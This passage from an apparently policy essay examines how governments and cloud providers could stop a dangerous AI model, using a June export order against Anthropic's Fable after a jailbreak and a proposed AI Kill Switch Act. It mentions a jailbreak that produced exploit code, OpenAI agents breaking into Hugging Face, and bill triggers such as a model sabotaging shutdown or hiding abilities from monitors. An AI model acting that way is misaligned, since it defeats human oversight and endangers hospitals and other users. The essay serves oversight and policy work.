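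Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic's foreign employees and American organisations on an approved list could use Mythos again, but Fable remained unavailable. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

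In return, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these go to an older model instead. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. It presents these as commitments rather than legal duties, but Commerce could presumably send another letter if the company broke them.

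Anthropic's later tests suggest that the stop achieved little. All eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, but the government hasn't published that assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

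### What the stop did to users, defenders and cloud providers

Fable had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so few customers can have depended on it heavily. But Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Legion, which has employees in Canada, claimed every day of the order disrupted its product and operations. A model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw.

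Defenders lost more. Those on the approved list had no access to Mythos for 14 days, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The order also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic for the first two weeks, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the fault.

The warning started with Amazon's researchers, even though Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells to it. This complicates the argument that such ties give a cloud provider a reason to keep quiet. The researchers found the problem by testing the model, and a provider's records of chip use could not have revealed it. Amazon also builds rival models, so a critic could question its motives.

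The cloud companies played little part in stopping the models. Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic, which withdrew the models and later arranged their return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a cloud provider could or would stop a model if its developer refused to.

### Was the order legal?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters are among the fastest tools the government has because they take effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said they also don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application would.

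Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. But the order covered every foreign national, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence, and Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented.

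Using a model also probably doesn't count as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, not the model's weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought Commerce lacked this power.

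The government's best reply is that access lets a foreign developer copy part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument because export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct much of its source code.

No court settled the matter. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could use the same kind of letter again, and Kessler said companies now know it has "tools" at its disposal. But the next developer might go straight to court, and a judge could suspend the order during an emergency.

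Export controls are also a weak way to stop a dangerous system because they are aimed at foreigners. The June order stopped both models for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. With the identity checks that supporters of cloud oversight want, the company could have kept the models running for Americans, including criminals.

### Other powers a government could use

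| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Doesn't cover purely domestic use |
| Defense Production Act | The government can put its own orders first, direct scarce resources and demand information | Designed to get things made, with no clear power to switch a service off |
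| Court order | A judge can order a company to stop, within hours if necessary | Somebody must show that the company is probably breaking the law |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Covers only the European market |

American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so emergency economic powers can apply to computing. But the statute behind these powers protects "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. The powers would be better suited to ordering a company to stop serving a particular foreign group than to ordering it to shut a model down.

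President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. A president might argue that the Act's power to direct scarce resources includes taking chips away from a dangerous project. That would stretch the Act further from its purpose than the reporting requirement did, and a developer would probably challenge it.

Courts can act quickly when conduct is clearly illegal. In February 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to have 277 internet addresses cut off, without warning their owners, because criminals were using them to control infected computers. A prosecutor could seek a similar order against the attackers in the hospital emergency. An order against the developer would be harder to get, because no federal law forbids a company from running a model that might be dangerous.

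The Commission's power is the only one in the table written specifically for AI models, and it has been enforceable since August 2026. But the procedure usually begins with an evaluation of the model, which takes time. Withdrawing a model from Europe also wouldn't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### The proposed kill switch law

An American law written for this purpose would remove much of the legal doubt. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a single account. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after consulting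 the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence.

The secretary would first have to determine that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage
- a model hid its abilities or actions from the systems that monitor it
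- a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended

A jailbreak that hasn't led to any of these isn't on the list, so the bill would probably not have allowed the June order. The bill also wouldn't help at hour 10 of the hospital emergency, when the developer has found the attackers but nobody has been hurt. Lawmakers could add a trigger for imminent danger, but that would give officials more room to misjudge.

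The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it also seems to leave out models that a developer uses only internally. Loss of control may well begin with those models. A cloud provider that sells access to another company's model might be covered if it earned enough from those sales, but one that only rents out chips would not.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. This is sensible, because an order that waited for an appeal would come too late to stop an attack that lasts three days. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, but a company whose model brought in $30 million a day could defy the order and still take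 in more than it lost until a court stepped in.

Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, he will have a Democratic majority in both chambers but may face a hostile president. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalls that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost the midterms, and also notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

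### What each party has to do

The developer has the simplest job, at least when it hosts the model itself. It turns off public access, ends any running agent tasks, and stops its own staff from using the model. It should keep the weights and records, as the bill would require, because investigators will need them. Anthropic showed in June that a willing company can cut off its customers within hours.

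To stop a dangerous system, a cloud provider takes the model off sale if it sells access to it, and closes the account if it rents machines to the developer or an attacker. A large developer could keep each major model in a separate account so that closing one would not interrupt its other work. The provider's night staff would need to know whose orders to accept, and its contract would need to let it act on them without being sued.

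Hospitals and banks that use a model need a replacement if it is stopped. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that worries about continuity appeared as soon as Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The easiest replacement is an earlier version of the same model, unless it has the same fault. One hospital can switch to another developer, but there may not be enough capacity for all of them to do so. If two developers each serve half the market and run at 70% of capacity, stopping one leaves the other with demand equal to 140% of its capacity. Somebody would then have to give emergency departments priority over customers such as marketing agencies.

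A stop can therefore hurt people even when it is justified, so officials should look for a less drastic measure first. The bill asks CISA to consider measures ranging from slowing a model down or disabling one ability to shutting it off completely. In June, the government and Anthropic could have tried blocking security-related requests from everyone except approved defenders, which might have kept Fable available for everything else.

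### Copies that nobody can recall

One of the eight models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The US government can't withdraw it, and would find it difficult to withdraw American open-weight models too, because the export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. A government could ask websites to remove the files and cloud providers not to run them, but neither step would affect copies already on people's own machines.

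Stolen copies are harder to stop, because the thief has no customers to lose and no reason to obey an order. If the copy is on an American company's servers, the provider can close the account once somebody identifies it. If a hostile state holds the copy in its own data centre, the remaining options are diplomacy, sanctions and sabotage, and sabotage could start a conflict.

An American cloud company would probably have to obey a US government order to stop a system at its data centre in Frankfurt, although the German government might object if German hospitals lost a service without warning. To stop a system at a foreign company's data centre abroad, the US government would need the host government's help, and ordinary requests for legal assistance between countries often take months.

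### False alarms, delay and abuse

As a rough rule, officials should stop a model when the chance of disaster multiplied by the damage is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose a stop costs the model's users $50 million a day and the possible disaster would cost $10 billion. An 18-day stop costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 9%. A three-day stop costs $150 million and is worthwhile if the chance is above 1.5%.

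Those figures assume that the stop would prevent the disaster. If attackers could switch to another model in half of cases, the two thresholds would double to 18% and 3%. Anthropic's claim about the eight other models is therefore very important, and the House members were right to ask about it.

Short stops therefore need much less evidence than long ones. Officials could be allowed to order a three-day pause on a credible report, but need stronger evidence to extend it. In June, three days might have been enough for CAISI, Amazon and Anthropic to run the same test together. An agency might renew the pause out of habit, so someone outside it should have to approve any extension.

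False alarms also do harm that the calculation leaves out. Mengesha argues that they damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax it. After two or three needless shutdowns, companies might fight the fourth order, which could be a necessary one. Delay does harm faster than false alarms do. In the hospital emergency, the attackers brought down the first hospital network only 20 hours after losing their first accounts.

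The June export order also raised suspicion of abuse. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

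Some facts suggest the government was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The complaint came from one of the company's own investors, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. OpenAI also faced pressure. On 26 June it released its next model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. The evidence doesn't prove a vendetta, but one can't be ruled out because the government has published no test for these decisions.

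Having no government power to stop a model would be worse than having one, because the decision would then belong entirely to a company that loses money by stopping. Anthropic, one such company, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Critics of the bill fear that a kill switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that it would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. For example, a criminal who could forge a shutdown order might turn off the AI systems that hospitals rely on. To guard against this, two officials at separate agencies could be required to confirm each order, which would take minutes rather than days.

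A government can also abuse this power by not using it. It may hesitate to shut down a model that its army depends on, and a president may be lenient with a friendly company. Lawmakers could guard against both kinds of abuse by requiring the agency to apply one published test to every developer and to explain any decision not to act to Congress in confidence.

### Deciding in advance

Most of these questions are easier to settle before anyone knows which company will be affected. In his March 2026 paper, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and point out gaps.

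For a jailbreak like the one in June, the filings might have looked like this:

| Party | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its researchers get past a developer's safeguards | It tells the developer and CAISI the same day and hands over the prompts |
| Developer | An outsider reports a serious jailbreak | It tries to reproduce it within 24 hours and blocks the affected ability meanwhile |
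| Government | CAISI confirms an ability that no other public model offers | It orders a three-day pause, with written reasons |
| Hospital | Its model goes offline | It moves urgent work to a named replacement and does the rest by hand |

Comparing the plans matters most because it can reveal conflicts that would otherwise come to light only on the day of the shutdown. Forty hospitals might name the same developer as their replacement, while that developer plans to turn away new customers in a crisis, even though each plan looks sensible alone.

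Leading developers have already promised to hold back models that lack the required safeguards, and have named who decides. Mengesha objects that these promises are internal and treat each danger separately, so a hospital cannot learn from them what to expect. He also notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without them, so a plan made in advance can allow for less caution as well as more.

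Companies have reasons to resist making specific plans, since a vague one leaves managers free to decide later and strengthens their position in negotiations. Filing a plan also commits a company to little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Mengesha suggests that companies put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, and that good plans could help them win government contracts. A company might respond by choosing triggers that are almost impossible to meet, so the independent panel would have to judge the triggers as well as the promised actions.

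No set of scenarios will cover every situation, so the plans would work best as defaults that officials and managers may depart from if they record why. Even a plan that fits the situation poorly would help, because everyone would already know whom to call and what the others were likely to do.

After the June suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The scale will be more useful if the government adopts it too, because in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

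Governments could prepare agreements with one another in the same way. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, countries took five months to adopt a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines, which attracted little interest until the accident. An equivalent draft for AI could specify whom to contact in each country, how quickly a government must respond to a request to cut off machines on its territory, and what evidence the requesting country must supply. Governments unwilling to sign it now could still agree on the wording, so that after an accident they would only have to decide whether to sign.
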